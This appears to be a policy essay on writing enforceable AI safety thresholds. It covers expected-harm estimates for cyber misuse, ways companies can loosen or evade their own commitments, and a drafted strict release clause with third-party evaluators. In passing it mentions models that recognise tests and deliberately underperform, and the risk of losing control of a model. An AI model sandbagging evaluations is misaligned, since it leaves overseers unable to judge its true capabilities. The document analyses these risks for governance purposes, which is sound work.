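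A threshold could also limit expected harm instead of capability. Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attacks a year by the chance that each succeeds and the damage from a success, then subtract the harm that would happen without AI. This accounts for safeguards as well as the model, so a model could fail if anyone could download it but pass if only vetted users had access. They estimate that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add about $68bn a year to the cost of cybercrime. To stay under $1bn, a benchmark borrowed from state AI laws, a company would have to cut dangerous access to about 1.5 percent of what a public release would allow.

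The researchers acknowledge that most of the inputs are their own assumptions. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs $500bn a year, with a 90 percent range of $100bn to $1tn. The access a company could allow falls from about 7 percent at the low end of that range to 0.7 percent at the high end. Nearly three-quarters of the added harm comes from phishing, email fraud and ordinary malware, so the limit would depend mainly on common crime, not catastrophe. For biological weapons, the researchers found too little evidence to set a number.

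Jackson and colleagues add that models of this kind cover only selected scenarios and so may underestimate total harm, whereas a safety limit should err toward overestimating it. A company that wanted to pass could also adjust the model's many assumptions to lower its estimate. Expected harm therefore seems better suited to decisions about systems that already meet a minimum safety standard than to setting that standard.

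Common minimum thresholds would weaken the argument from rivals' conduct, since every company would face the same trigger. Anterola and colleagues propose extra safeguards for any model that, at a fixed computing budget, completes the simulated network attack often enough to rule out a success rate of zero. They want to prevent one lucky run from triggering the safeguards, but a single success already rules out a rate of zero. Even so, the proposal would have treated GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview alike.

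The danger is that companies will agree only on the loosest version of a threshold. For AI that speeds up AI research, the proposed common minimum is progress at five times its earlier pace for at least three months. Three months at that pace produces 15 months of progress, a gain of one year. A company would gain the same amount by sustaining Anthropic's threshold, double the earlier pace, for a year. But a company that sustained four times the earlier pace for a year would gain three years without reaching the common minimum. On this measure, Anthropic's models improved at about 2.7 times the earlier pace in the 134 days before Mythos Preview.

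Leaving exceptions to an outside body would force a company to ask for them openly. Sometimes that is enough to stop a bad request, as when Boeing withdrew its request for an exemption for the MAX 7's anti-icing system. But the Endangered Species Committee skipped its usual tests in 2026 on grounds of national security, and an AI company competing with foreign rivals could easily make the same argument. An emergency exception should therefore expire quickly, and the applicant should still have to show that no safer alternative would work.

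Someone must also be able to enforce the rule. Under the Delaney Clause, outside groups could petition and sue when the FDA was slow. In California, a developer faces a fine of up to $1m for breaking its own framework, but Anterola and colleagues point out that no existing body could enforce a shared minimum. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have "employee-like access". Such evaluators can spot a quiet change to a test, but unless they can stop a release, they can only report it. They also need to be independent. Participants in the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper thought no organisation should both audit a developer and provide services to it.

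A scheduled review keeps a rule from going out of date, which happened to the Delaney Clause when chemists' tests improved. It also gives lobbyists a regular opportunity to weaken the rule. The workshop participants preferred reviews prompted by events, such as a much more capable model, to a fixed calendar alone. Two safeguards would make review less risky. The old rule could stay in force until a new one replaced it, so that nobody gained from delay. Companies could also be required to list every change and say whether it tightened or loosened the rule, as Zhu proposes.

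### One clause, drafted twice

Suppose a company writes this threshold:

> If our tests show that a model can carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, we will not release it until appropriate safeguards are in place.

The company can avoid the threshold in all five ways. It can decide that an attack was not "serious", or that a trial with 10,000 customers is not a "release". It can test the model with only ten attempts and a small computing budget. It can call weak safeguards "appropriate" because a rival's are weaker. It can use the model internally for months before testing it, and it can rewrite the clause the day before a launch.

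A stricter version might read:

> 1. Before the company uses a model for anything except testing, an evaluator chosen by the regulator will give it 60 attempts at an unpublished simulated attack on a defended corporate network. The model will have the best tools and the largest computing budget available to any user.
> 2. If the model succeeds even once, or the evaluator cannot get a valid result, the company may not use or release it until the evaluator has tried for 30 days to get the same attack past the safeguards and failed.
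> 3. The model's commercial value and other companies' conduct do not affect these requirements.
> 4. Only the regulator may grant an exception, and only to defend against an attack already under way. It must publish its reasons, and the exception ends after 30 days.
> 5. The regulator will review the test every year and whenever a model completes it. The old test applies until a new one is ready. A change that loosens this rule takes effect after 12 months and does not cover models already in training.

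Naming the test makes the threshold harder to redefine. Giving the model 60 attempts cuts the chance of missing one that succeeds 5 percent of the time from 60 percent to under 5 percent. Paragraph 3 rules out the argument that a model adds little to existing danger. The company gains nothing by postponing the test, because it can't use the model until the test is done, and it can't loosen the rule for a model already in training.

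The clause still has serious gaps. A model that succeeds in 1 percent of attempts has a 55 percent chance of passing, and a criminal could try hundreds of times. A model might also be bad at this attack but good at a different one. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview could already complete such an attack in April 2026, so a regulator writing the clause now would need a harder test to tell newer models apart.

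The strictness also has disadvantages. The company could not use a new model to find and repair flaws in its own software until the evaluator had finished, and one freak success would delay it by at least a month. A company also could not adopt the clause on its own, because only a law could give a regulator these powers, and a later legislature could repeal that law.

### Limits of the comparison

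Most AI thresholds have no court to interpret them and no legislature to protect them. The D.C. Circuit could tell the FDA that only Congress could relax the Delaney Clause, but a company's managers can reinterpret or replace their own policy. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of twelve companies gave internal auditors no role, and that most used phrases like "may consider" for decisions as serious as pausing development. The lack of a neutral judge to settle ambiguities is a reason for stricter wording. But a company can still withdraw a strict commitment, as Anthropic did with its original, fairly strict promise to pause. That is a stronger reason to put a threshold in law if it is meant to be non-negotiable.

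Competition is a reason to make one company's promises flexible but rules that bind every company strict. The Delaney Clause applied to every food company, so a firm that obeyed it did not lose customers to a rival that used a banned additive. But if only one AI company withholds a model that could help criminals, the criminals may use another company's instead.

But this argument applies only to dangers that a rival's model could create instead. Suppose five companies each run an independent 2 percent risk of losing control of a model in a given year. The chance that at least one loses control is 9.6 percent. If one company stops and the others do not speed up, the chance falls to 7.8 percent. Careless rivals therefore give a company less excuse to relax control of its own models than to relax its protections against misuse. Amodei also argues that restraint can spread, because recruits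 who choose Anthropic for a safety practice tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in the practice. Anthropic has an obvious motive to believe this, and the pattern of weakening that Zhu found suggests strong pressure in the opposite direction.

AI tests are immature, which is a reason to keep test methods flexible but respond strictly to doubt about whether a model has crossed a threshold. Toxicologists had an accepted way to find out whether a dye caused cancer in rats, but AI tests go out of date within months, and a model may recognise a test and deliberately underperform. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that their models had crossed a threshold, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A regulator needs to be able to replace a bad test quickly, and a detailed statute would make that difficult.

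British safety law puts the burden of proof on the employer, who knows most about the risk. Applied rigidly to AI, that rule could ban every advanced model, because no test can prove that a model lacks an ability. Under a sensible compromise, a developer that can't rule out a dangerous ability would first add safeguards, as Anthropic did in May 2025, and halt only if those safeguards failed their own test.

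The possibility of irreversible harm is the best reason for stricter rules. Aviation regulators can learn from accidents, as they did with the 737 MAX, but nobody could correct a policy this way after an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of control over AI. If 99 releases each bring £1bn of benefit and the hundredth does £1tn of harm, society ends up about £900bn worse off, and it may be too late to learn from the mistake. Nobody can check such figures in advance either because, as Jackson and colleagues observe, validating them would require the events they are meant to help prevent.

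Delay may also do irreversible harm. Patients may die before a cure arrives or, as Amodei fears, an authoritarian state may build powerful AI first. These harms are a reason to keep the list of absolute limits short. When the risk is ordinary fraud, a company can release a model, watch what happens and withdraw it if necessary, unless it has published the weights, which it can't recall.
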